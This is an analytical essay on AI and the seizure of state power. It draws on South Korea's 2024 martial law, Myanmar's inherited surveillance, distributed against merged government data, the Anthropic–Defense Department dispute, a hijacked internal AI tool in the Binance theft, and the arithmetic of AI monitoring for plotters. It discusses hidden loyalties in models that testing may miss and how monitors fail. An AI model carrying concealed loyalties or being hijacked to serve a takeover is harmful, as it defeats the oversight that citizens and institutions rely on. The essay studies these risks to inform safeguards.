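An audit might also trigger the coup it was meant to prevent. Officers who learned that the president was arming a private guard might decide to strike before the guard was ready. They would have less excuse to do so in a country where parliament could cut off the guard's money or a court could order it to disband. An audit therefore seems most likely to lower both risks where someone can lawfully act on its findings. No study has yet tested this for audits that use AI.

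The trade-off between the two risks may also be weaker in democracies. Most of the evidence for it comes from dictatorships, where the threat of a coup helps restrain the ruler, as courts, legislatures and elections do elsewhere. An elected president who no longer fears a coup still has to face voters. A democracy could, for example, let military investigators use AI to look for plots among officers but forbid anyone to use it on the messages of judges, election officials and civil servants. This would make plotters in the army easier to catch while still letting officials discuss among themselves whether an order from the president was legal.

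## Whether replacing people removes a check

The danger of replacing soldiers and officials with AI depends partly on how often seizures of power fail because such people refuse to take part. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, which voted within three hours to lift it. Courts, prosecutors and journalists have since reconstructed who obeyed him, who stalled and who refused, so we can ask what an AI might have done in their place at each step.

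### Martial law in Seoul

Yoon announced martial law at 22:27 on 3 December. South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, has a constitutional right to demand that martial law end, so its members could stop him if they managed to meet. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the English version of the Constitutional Court verdict that removed him from office, describes his orders. He had the defence minister send troops to the Assembly, and he told the army's special warfare commander to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. He phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. Military counterintelligence tried to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders.

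The force also brought more than 10,000 live rounds, though commanders did not issue them to individual soldiers, according to Defence Ministry data in *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*. Parliament's secretary-general said around 280 troops broke into the Assembly (The Korea Times, 2024).

Some officials resisted early. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes a colonel who controlled the airspace over Seoul and refused entry to the helicopters three times because those requesting it would not say clearly why the helicopters were coming. All seven members of the counterintelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Another military lawyer told her army corps that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although others did. The deputy head of the intelligence service did not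 help with the arrests, even though Yoon personally phoned to ask.

The order to remove the lawmakers went down two chains of command but was not carried out in either. A special forces brigade commander testified that his superior, Kwak Jong-geun, had relayed the president's order and added that the troops should cut the electricity if necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. But when field commanders reported that they could not proceed, Kwak told them to stay where they were, according to The Korea Times (2024).

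The second chain ran through the command that defends the capital. According to Hankyoreh 21's *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026), Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's superior told him at about 00:42 to send men into the building and drag the lawmakers out. Cho agreed, then phoned back a minute later and asked his superior to reconsider, saying his unit could not do this alone. He testified that he never passed the order on to the 15 men he had inside the grounds. He told prosecutors that he didn't know the law but clearly felt he shouldn't do it.

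Meanwhile, lawmakers were finding ways in. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, used a livestream to call on citizens to turn out, and thousands did, according to To Vima's *The Six Hours of Chaos That Dragged South Korea Into Martial Law*. Police let some lawmakers and aides through the main gate and then closed it again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *This is my workplace!* One lawmaker told the BBC that he climbed a 1.5-metre fence after police turned him away despite his identification. Protesters lifted another lawmaker over. Crowds also obstructed military vehicles, though police cleared a path for one of them, according to ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*. At 01:02 the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, and security forces began leaving within minutes, according to The Independent.

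### How much the refusals mattered

The Constitutional Court credited the lawmakers' quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. "Passive" seems the right word, since most of the troops went where their commanders sent them and the police did close the gates. A Reuters account in BusinessWorld treats the quick vote as central to Yoon's failure, and that vote depended on people outside the chain of command as well as on reluctance within it.

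Accounts of the delays also differ. Won credits the airspace controller with holding the helicopters up for 40 minutes. For *On the day martial law was declared*, Kang and Kim (2026) obtained the radio transcript, which shows the helicopters waiting outside Seoul for only about 12 minutes, until 23:11. The delay was 25 minutes if counted from the controller's first refusal, at 22:46. Even a small delay could have mattered, because the lawmakers had so little time to spare. A second group of special forces, after boarding slowly at their base, landed at the Assembly at 01:14, 12 minutes after the vote.

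The best-known refusal came too late to affect the vote. Cho told his reinforcements not to cross a bridge to the Assembly, but the officer leading them put that call at about 01:20. Cho's failure to relay the earlier order did come in time, but he also passed on a revised order to clear a path for special forces bringing lawmakers out. The government gave him a medal in 2025. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that the Defence Ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders.

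One special counsel later decided not to charge him, but a second indicted him in August 2026 for helping to blockade the Assembly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. His lawyers say he thought the call-out was a drill and deliberately kept his troops back. Herald Business reports evidence that he told the men at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons, which could suggest either restraint or a plan to use force on the lawmakers.

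Yoon also prepared badly. The court that sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026 found that his plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Both sides appealed. A president who had sealed the building before announcing anything might have succeeded with equally reluctant troops.

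People do not always refuse. In a separate case, an appeals court found that Yoon had earlier approved drone flights into North Korea, hoping to provoke a response that would justify martial law. The flights went ahead under human commanders. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court also sentenced the former head of the drone command.

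### What machines would have changed

Automation could have helped or hindered Yoon, depending on whether he could change the machines' instructions. The last two columns of this table are conjecture.

| Step | What people did | Machines that obey only the president | Machines with rules he can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing helicopters into Seoul | A colonel refused three times | Give clearance at once | Refuse any flight without a stated purpose |
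| Closing the Assembly | Police let some lawmakers in, and others climbed the fence | Detect every climber and alert guards | Open the gate to anyone who is a lawmaker |
| Finding 14 people to arrest | An intelligence official gave no help | Search phone and camera data | Require a warrant |
| Removing the lawmakers | Commanders stalled | Enter and remove them | Refuse |
| Calling citizens to the Assembly | The opposition leader used a livestream | Block the stream | Leave it running |

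Automating the search for the 14 people would take the least new technology. Counterintelligence asked another agency for their locations, which gave an official there the chance to ignore the request. If Counterintelligence had had its own facial recognition and phone data, it would not have needed to ask. Replacing the soldiers who entered the Assembly would take far more capable machines.

Some of the refusals would be easy to write into software. The airspace controller, for example, applied an ordinary rule about stating the purpose of a flight. Judging the legality of martial law itself is much harder. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule on it, and an AI designed to refuse illegal orders would have had only minutes to decide. But a narrow rule against keeping lawmakers from voting might have been enough, because the court found that obstructing the Assembly violated the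 constitution's guarantee that lawmakers can demand an end to martial law.

Stalling is harder to reproduce in software, which normally either carries out an instruction or rejects it. Cho could say yes, raise a practical objection and wait, without openly defying anyone or being sure that the order was illegal. The officers in Seoul improvised, but designers would have to plan any delay beforehand, for instance by requiring a second authority to confirm any order to use force inside parliament.

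Machines would also respond to a crowd differently from soldiers. An opposition spokeswoman once grabbed the barrel of a soldier's rifle that was pointed at her and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed away. A robot would feel no shame, but it would also feel no fear, so it might be less likely than a frightened soldier to fire by mistake.

Machines that obeyed Yoon might also have kept trying to enter after the vote. According to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, an aide to Cho's superior testified that Yoon phoned to say the troops should keep trying to enter even if the motion passed, and that he could declare martial law two or three more times. The troops left instead. The lawmakers had no force of their own, so their vote ended the crisis only because armed people accepted it.

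A ruler could weaken this check well before robots can replace soldiers. In a comment on Roff's 2016 post about autonomous weapons and repression, a reader of the political science blog Duck of Minerva gave the example of remotely operated riot-control robots. The operators would be fewer than the police they replaced and would work in a handful of places. There, digital records would make them easy to supervise, and a few armed loyalists could control many unarmed staff. An operator would find it harder to stall under these conditions than Cho did.

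### Why armies with more armour attempt fewer coups

Armies have replaced manpower with machinery before, and Choulis and colleagues found fewer coup attempts where armies had more armoured vehicles per soldier. They had vehicle figures only for odd-numbered years and estimated the figures for even-numbered years by averaging.

In the study's model, a country with more armour than three-quarters of the observations is about half as likely to have an attempt in a given year as a country with none. That level of armour is roughly three vehicles per 100 soldiers, converted from the study's logarithmic scale. At the highest level in the data, the yearly probability falls to about 0.6 per cent. These predictions use 4,415 of the study's 6,153 country-years, ending in 2014, because some control variables cover a shorter period.

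Choulis and colleagues think armoured vehicles deter plotters by making a coup bloodier if the army splits. Plotters have to work in secret, so they can't be sure which units will join them. If some resist, two armoured forces may end up fighting in the capital. Officers know roughly how many vehicles each unit has, so they can foresee how bad the fighting might be and are harder to bluff. Tanks are also conspicuous. Armies usually keep them outside the capital, and driving them in warns the government and gives civilians time to block the streets.

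Their main example is the failed Turkish coup of 2016. The plotters sent dozens of tanks and other armoured vehicles into Ankara and Istanbul, which alerted the government's supporters. Civilians blocked the gates of military bases, which kept many tanks from getting out. Armoured units clashed in several places, and both sides suffered many casualties. Turkey shows how much harm such an attempt can do, but the prospect of that harm did not deter these plotters.

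Another possible explanation is that new equipment keeps officers content. The result holds when Choulis and colleagues control for military spending, which counts against this explanation, but spending is a crude measure of contentment. The result also holds when they allow for the fact that coup risk may affect how much armour a government buys. But they have no data on which units hold the vehicles or what officers feared, so they can't observe the proposed mechanism directly. They also found that armour made no difference to whether coup attempts succeeded.

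### Whether robots would deter plotters too

Tanks need crews, and the crews answer to commanders who may disagree, so a plotter has to get those commanders to act together. An autonomous force under one command largely removes this problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a coup will succeed only if ten armoured units all join or stand aside, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that none resists is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If victory is worth 1 to the plotter, a battle is worth −*C* and doing nothing is worth 0, the plotter should act only if 0.35 is greater than 0.65 × *C*, so *C* must be below about 0.54. Now suppose that all ten units obey a single command system, which the plotter has a 90 per cent chance of controlling. The plotter should then act if 0.9 is greater than 0.1 × *C*, so *C* need only be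 below 9.

Giving ten robot units to ten separate commanders would bring the chance of success back down to 35 per cent, if the commanders decided independently and no one could override them. Many separately commanded systems might therefore preserve the deterrent. Armies also have a military reason to divide their equipment. Choulis and colleagues note that even rulers who favour one loyal unit usually have to give armour to others, because they may need it against a foreign enemy. That reason would be weaker for robots if one command could send them all wherever needed.

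Separate command of robots might still deter a coup less than separate command of tanks does. Officers fear that a coup will turn into a civil war within the army, but a battle between robots could kill far fewer soldiers. If that lowered *C* from 1 to 0.3, the plotter in the example would go ahead even with ten independent commanders. Civilian deaths could keep *C* high, though a plotter may care less about those.

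Small drones would also be less conspicuous than tanks. They could take off from inside the capital and fly over a crowd that would stop an armoured column. In this respect they resemble infantry, which Choulis and colleagues think may be better suited to coups. The plotters who overthrew Ghana's government in 1966 attacked the president's residence with infantry to avoid detection.

The study excludes takeovers by incumbents, so it doesn't show what would happen in a case like Yoon's. A single command would probably make a coup harder for colonels, who would have no troops of their own. It would make a takeover easier for whoever controlled the system, who could well be the president.

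### Military AI in late 2026

If Yoon had made his attempt in 2026, he would still have needed soldiers to clear the Assembly. The American military uses of AI that Forethought describes, such as Claude's reported help with targeting in Iran, support operations without replacing the people who carry them out. These uses may reduce the number of analysts and planners who could object. Forethought expects that general-purpose AI could eventually command entire battalions.

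Forethought would like Congress to set limits before then, possibly through the defence and intelligence bills that must pass every year. A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department has already drawn lawmakers' attention to autonomous weapons. One of Forethought's proposals is to cap how much autonomous force one person can command, which would recreate some of the division of control that tank crews provide now. Another is geofencing, or programming weapons not to operate in certain places. A geofence around the National Assembly could have kept robots out while the lawmakers voted, if Yoon could not have switched it off.

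## Who controls the systems a state adopts

If Yoon had sent robots to the National Assembly and a geofence had kept them out, whoever controlled the geofence could also have blocked robots that a lawful president sent to defend the building during a real attack. Taking control of a system away from one person gives it to someone else, so how well this kind of safeguard works depends on the people who end up in control.

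AI adoption concentrates control when it creates a control point, meaning a system, account, supplier or office through which someone can direct or shut off many functions of the state. It spreads control when several bodies each run part of a system and can see what the others do. Judging which has happened requires knowing who can direct the system, who can see how they use it, and what happens when control of it passes to someone else. A government may give little thought to who will control the systems it buys in the future, because it expects to use them itself.

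### Myanmar's cameras

On 14 December 2020, Myanmar's elected government began running 335 surveillance cameras in eight townships of the capital, Naypyidaw. According to Human Rights Watch, software scanned faces and number plates and alerted the authorities to anyone on a wanted list. The cameras were the first phase of a project called "Safe City", which the government justified as a way to fight crime. The army seized power on 1 February 2021 and took over the cameras.

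It is unclear who could direct the system before the coup. The government had approved it without public consultation, and Human Rights Watch found little information about which officials could see the data. Huawei, which made most of the equipment, said the recognition software came from other companies and that Huawei had no part in running the system or storing the data. The elected leaders may never have fully controlled the system, since Myanmar's 2008 constitution let the army chief choose the minister in charge of the police.

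No law specifically protected the personal data that the cameras collected. The main legal limit on the cameras was a section of a 2017 privacy law that required a court order for surveillance. The junta suspended that section on 13 February, within two weeks of taking power, along with the sections on home searches and on detention without a court order.

Fulcrum's *Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism* reports that the authorities have arrested protesters after matching their faces to camera footage. In May 2022 the army began building a much larger system, a national database. By late 2023 it said it had digitised over 52 million biometric identity records, enough to cover nearly the whole population. Terminals at checkpoints, hotels and transport hubs check people against a central watchlist. They reportedly flagged at least 1,657 people for arrest between March and May 2025.

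Besides the cameras, the army inherited the elected government's 2016 rule that people register SIM cards in their real names. It tightened enforcement and linked each number to the identity database. Most autocrats who import surveillance technology buy it for their own use, but here an elected government bought some of what the army later took over. The government's intentions did not limit how the army used these systems after overthrowing it.

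There is no evidence that Myanmar's camera network, which was small and less than two months old, affected the army's decision to stage the coup or the coup's success. The army had ruled the country for decades, already commanded the soldiers it needed, and had rejected the result of the November 2020 election. The cameras were useful afterwards for finding people who resisted. That matters to a state's vulnerability because seizing power includes keeping it.

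The junta might have bought similar equipment even if it had not inherited any. The Naypyidaw project cost only $1.2 million, and Chinese companies have continued to supply the regime. Registering tens of millions of phone users takes longer, so the registrations it inherited may have been more valuable than the equipment. According to Fulcrum, the system is still not fully integrated, and the authorities rely heavily on informants and watchlists compiled by hand.

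### Linked databases and merged ones

How a government organises its data affects how easily a new ruler can use it. In a central design, the state keeps its records in one place, where one account may be able to search them all. In a distributed design, separate bodies keep their own records, and anyone who wants to combine them has to ask each body.

Estonia has used a distributed design since 2001. Its X-Road software lets bodies such as the tax authority, the police and the population register query one another's databases. *X-Road Architecture*, published by the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions, explains that each request goes directly from one body's server to the other's, without passing through a central store. The body that owns the data decides who may ask for what. Both servers log the exchange with a digital signature and a time stamp, so a ministry that looks up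 a judge's address leaves a record in another agency's files. Estonians can also see on the state portal which agencies have looked at their data, though not for every database.

X-Road has a central server, run by the state's Information System Authority, that lists the members and gives their servers the list of certificates to trust. Someone who controlled it could cut an agency off from the rest of the government, but could not use it to read the agency's records. Distributing the data therefore removes central control over the state's records but not over communication between its agencies.

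The United States has moved towards centralizing its government records. American agencies traditionally kept their records separate, partly because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing and a 1988 amendment requires written agreements for many kinds of computer matching. In Executive Order 14243, signed in March 2025, President Trump told agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, data, software systems" and other technology, and to help agencies share and consolidate their records. The stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse, which is a reasonable aim. The Government Accountability Office put improper federal payments at about $162 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, and an agency needs access to death records to stop paying pensions to people who have died.

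The Social Security Administration holds data on almost everyone in the country. In a lawsuit over access to that data, Tiffany Flick, the agency's former acting chief of staff, told the court that the acting commissioner had questioned why a member of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, needed such broad access. She said the White House then put someone else in charge. A federal judge in Maryland barred the team from seeing records that identified people, with limited exceptions. In June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted that order while the case continued.

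In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected some of what it had told the court. It said team members had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and that the agency could not determine exactly what they had shared. One member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. The agency said it had not yet seen evidence that the group received any of its data. Signing such an agreement is far from seizing power, but the agency took strikingly long to learn of it. On X-Road, a request to another body's database would have left a log with that body, though the log would not show what an official did with the data afterwards.

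Dividing a state's databases among separate administrators makes small leaks more likely but a complete takeover much less likely. Suppose a state has 20 databases, each with its own administrator, and a plotter has an independent 5 per cent chance of winning over each administrator. The plotter has a 64 per cent chance of getting into at least one database but practically no chance of getting into all of them. If one administrator ran all 20, the plotter would have a 5 per cent chance of getting everything. Estonia had a small leak of this kind in 2021, when a hacker downloaded more than 280,000 identity photographs from a government database but did not get the rest of the state's records.

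The calculation works for an outsider or a group of colonels, but not for a president who can dismiss all 20 administrators, as the change of leadership at the Social Security Administration suggests. Separate databases help against an incumbent only if the law protects the people who run them or someone outside the executive reads the logs. They may still slow a takeover, because the president has to replace many officials and each replacement attracts attention.

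AI makes the choice between merged and distributed data more important. A ruler could do little with hundreds of millions of merged records when officials had to read them. A language model could search them for election officials who owe back taxes, for example, and draft a threatening letter to each. Estonia's experience doesn't prove that its distributed design would prevent this, since nobody has tried to seize the country since X-Road began and its courts are strong anyway. The argument for distributed data therefore rests on how the two designs work.

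### A supplier with limits of its own

A government that divides up its data may still depend on one company's AI to search it. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is about how much control such a company should have.

The Defense Department began using versions of Claude built for national security in March 2025, and that July it agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million to integrate AI across its work. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies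 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

Someone worried about an incumbent takeover might welcome Anthropic's limits, because a president who wanted to monitor millions of opponents would have to persuade the company or find another supplier. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. If he is right, "all lawful uses" could include many that the public would never have approved.

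Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary, Emil Michael, said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An elected government that had to phone a company in the middle of an attack would have lost some control over its own defence. A supplier that can refuse a president who is planning a takeover can also refuse a president who is resisting one. Company executives could also be the ones seizing power, as they are in many of the scenarios in which a few people have exclusive access to the best AI.

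Anthropic had little direct control over the models the department was using. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company presented unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. It also can't see what officials ask the model to do. One safeguard gives each request a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The limits on use exist only in the contract.

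This makes Anthropic less of a threat to the government, but also makes the company's limits a weaker check. If officials secretly used Claude to watch Americans, Anthropic might never find out. It could enforce its limits if it could see every request and stop the model, but that would give a private company the power that Hegseth objected to. A judge or congressional committee could hold that power more legitimately, but a contract between a company and the executive can't easily give it to them.

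Anthropic has more influence over future models than over deployed ones. It can't update a deployed Claude model as it would ordinary software, so it trains a complete replacement. The department and outside cloud companies test the replacement before anyone uses it. These tests should catch a model that refuses ordinary military work, but they may miss a well-hidden loyalty in any supplier's model, including models from companies that accept all lawful uses.

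### Two rulings on the same dispute

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled against it two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the panel's reasoning in detail.

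| | California, August 2026 | Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A military purchasing law, section 3252 | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None after deployment | It shapes each new version through training |
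| Why the government acted | To punish the company for its public criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The exclusion stands |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to about what counts as a risk. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but that the 2018 law covers more. The courts disagree more directly about the government's motives. Lin thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had proposed declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before the designation, and the day after he formally signed it, Michael emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

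The Washington majority gave more weight to the military's fears. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that they made no legal difference. It was also not reassured by the lack of a remote off switch, because the department will eventually need new models trained by Anthropic.

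Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was meant for people who act deceptively, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Her distinction is also relevant to seizures, because a government can debate a supplier's known limits, plan around them or buy from someone else, but it can't prepare for a backdoor it doesn't know about. An open limit still causes trouble if the government discovers during an emergency that it has no other supplier.

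Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar point about the pressure on contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If every supplier gives in, company executives will have less power over the military, and the president will face one fewer obstacle. Whether that makes the country harder to seize depends on whether Congress and the courts set their own limits.

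On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government was also expected to appeal in the California case, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

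The episode has already shown how quickly a president can remove a supplier, whatever the courts finally decide. The agency that manages the civil service blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Defense Department allowed itself up to six months. That suggests the models were harder to replace where more work depended on them, which is also where a supplier would have the most leverage. Lin later blocked the government-wide ban, but a ruler in the middle of a takeover might need to be free of the supplier's objections for only a few weeks.

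### Hijacked tools

Attackers can also take control of a system without its owner's knowledge. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's investigation found that they had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the company's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' money. A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* sees the theft as a warning about fake interviews and poorly secured workplace AI tools.

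The attackers needed access that Binance had already given to its staff and tools. They didn't have to win over its managers or even most of its engineers. A government that lets an AI assistant work across many ministries creates a similar risk, because anyone who takes over the assistant gains all of its access. Under a distributed design, each ministry could refuse the assistant's requests or notice that they had become unusual.

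Robbing a company is still much easier than seizing a state, because plotters who hijack a ministry's AI must then get soldiers and officials to accept their orders, whereas the Binance thieves had succeeded once the money moved. Hijacking seems more likely to help as one part of a coup, for example by cutting off the government's communications while troops move. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance responded by rebuilding its systems and cancelling the affected engineers' credentials. A government could reduce the danger beforehand by giving each AI tool access only to the records its current task requires and ending that access when the task is done.

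## Whether AI monitoring can detect a plot

An AI tool is less useful to hijackers if it can access only a few records, but a tool that looks for plotters needs access to many. A government therefore has to weigh the risk of misuse against the chance of finding a real plot. That chance depends on how well the tool can tell plotters from everyone else, which is hard because plotters are rare.

### The arithmetic of rare events

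Suppose 20 of a country's 100,000 officials are planning a coup. An AI monitor reads everyone's messages and flags 95 per cent of the plotters, but it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other officials. It flags 19 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 2 per cent of those it flags are plotters.

In general, if a fraction *p* of officials are plotters, and the monitor flags a fraction *s* of the plotters and *f* of everyone else, then plotters make up *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) of the people it flags. Here *p* is 0.0002, so the false alarm rate *f* would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent before even half of the flagged officials were plotters. If the monitor runs every month with a 1 per cent false alarm rate and makes fresh errors each time, it will flag about 11,400 innocent officials at least once in a year.

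The table shows how other arrangements would perform, again with invented numbers.

| Monitoring system | Plotters flagged | Innocent officials flagged | Plotters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check that flags 95% of plotters and 1% of others | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Two independent checks of this kind | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Two checks, the second of which wrongly confirms 30% of the innocent officials | 18 | 300 | 6% |
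| One strict check that flags 20% of plotters and 0.01% of others | 4 | 10 | 29% |

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Investigators might, for example, compare the flagged officials' messages with their travel records. But an official who is having an affair may write guarded messages and also travel at odd hours, and both checks would then wrongly flag the official. If many innocent people look suspicious in both kinds of record, the second check loses most of its benefit.

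The strict check misses 16 of the 20 plotters, but a government may need to find only one, who can then lead investigators to the others. If the monitor has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each plotter, it will flag at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time. However, the chances may not be independent. If the plotters all agree to meet in person and write nothing down, the monitor might miss all of them.

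### What a government does with the errors

A constitutional state needs evidence before it can dismiss or arrest anyone. If each case takes an investigator a week, the 1,019 people flagged by the first monitor would keep 20 investigators busy for about a year, and the coup might happen before they finish. Some of the innocent officials would sue or talk to the press. The state therefore has good reason to pay for a second check or use a stricter monitor.

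A ruler who doesn't care about evidence can dismiss all 1,019 people flagged, which removes 19 of the 20 plotters and only 1 per cent of the staff. The ruler may also want some of the falsely flagged officials gone, because those who criticise the president in private may be more likely to refuse an unlawful order, even if they aren't planning a coup. The monitor's inaccuracy therefore offers little protection against an incumbent takeover, since the ruler could still use it to remove officials who might resist.

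Purges do carry risks for the ruler. If 2 per cent of the 1,000 innocent officials became angry enough to join a conspiracy, there would be 20 new plotters, as many as at the start. Most would have lost the posts that made them dangerous, but their friends in the government and the army would still have theirs.

### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that better technology can't free autocrats from what it calls "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A regime must decide how suspicious someone has to look before the system flags them. If the threshold is low, the regime punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if it is high, real opponents escape.

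They expect the dilemma to persist partly because real threats are so rare. Citizens also adapt to surveillance by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or moving to private chats, so what a model learned last month may no longer apply. Officials manipulate the figures too. Local officials may hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may also overstate how reliable they are.

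Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes an argument that the more repressive a regime is, the less useful information its AI has to learn from, because people who fear repression reveal less. Coups would be especially hard to learn from, because they are rare and plotters in one country may behave quite differently from those in another.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could decide whether they could travel or leave home. The system wrongly sent some people into quarantine with no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. After protests spread across the country that November, the government abruptly lifted many of its restrictions, while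 the police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this swing between tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash".

In Iran, street cameras that detected women without headscarves didn't stop women from defying the dress code or prevent the huge protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, for which it still depended on people willing to shoot.

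These cases show that surveillance can fail to prevent mass protest, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can find a few colonels plotting a coup, because the health code wasn't built to detect conspiracies and public anger differs from a secret plan. Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. More computing power can't make plotters less rare, but a better model might make fewer errors. If the monitor in the example wrongly flagged one official in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would produce a single false alarm.

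They also expect a bottleneck if people have to verify every alert. That objection has weakened, because a language model could now read 1,000 files and pass the most worrying ones to investigators. Adaptation and false reporting are harder to overcome because they affect the information that every model receives.

The people a monitor flags are also more likely to be real plotters when a ruler watches a small group in which plotters are more common. Suppose 4 of a country's 200 senior commanders are plotting. The original monitor, with its 1 per cent false alarm rate, would on average flag nearly all four plotters and about two innocent commanders. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much more reliable when the state already has a suspect than when it searches millions of ordinary people. Monitoring regime insiders may therefore work better than their examples suggest, though commanders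 who know about the monitoring will be more careful.

AI monitoring can also deter plotters without detecting any. An officer who believes that software reads everything may never approach a colleague about a plot, even if the software is poor. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. The bluff is fragile because frightened people pretend to be loyal, which misleads the ruler about how much support the regime has. Once people see the system fail in public, they may suddenly stop fearing it.

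### Whether democratic overseers face the same dilemma

Democratic overseers also look for rare events among people who adapt to oversight. A minister can split a payment to avoid a procurement audit, and an audit office that has to show results may prefer easy cases to important ones. A democracy that searched all its officials' messages for signs of a coup would face the same false alarms shown in the table.

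But overseers worried about an incumbent takeover can concentrate on a few dozen powerful people they can already name. They can also look for particular acts, such as an order to postpone an election, rather than guess who is disloyal. If they reviewed 50 senior office-holders with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, they would get an average of one false alarm for every two reviews of the whole group. Each false alarm would also do less harm, because questioning a minister in parliament is a normal part of politics. The overseers' harder tasks are getting access to such an order and agreeing on whether it is lawful.

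Anastasopoulos and Lian think democracies have another advantage, because open protest and argument reveal mistakes and grievances that autocracies hide even from their own rulers. This openness seems more useful for correcting a monitor than for finding a plot. A free press is unlikely to know which colonels are meeting in secret. But a wrongly dismissed official can sue, and the case may expose a flaw in the software. Under a ruler who purges everyone the monitor flags, nobody can safely point out the error, so the monitor may keep making it.

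### Who gets the strongest tools first

Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in the software a state depends on before plotters or foreign powers exploit them. This works only if defenders have tools at least as good as the attackers' and enough time to use them.

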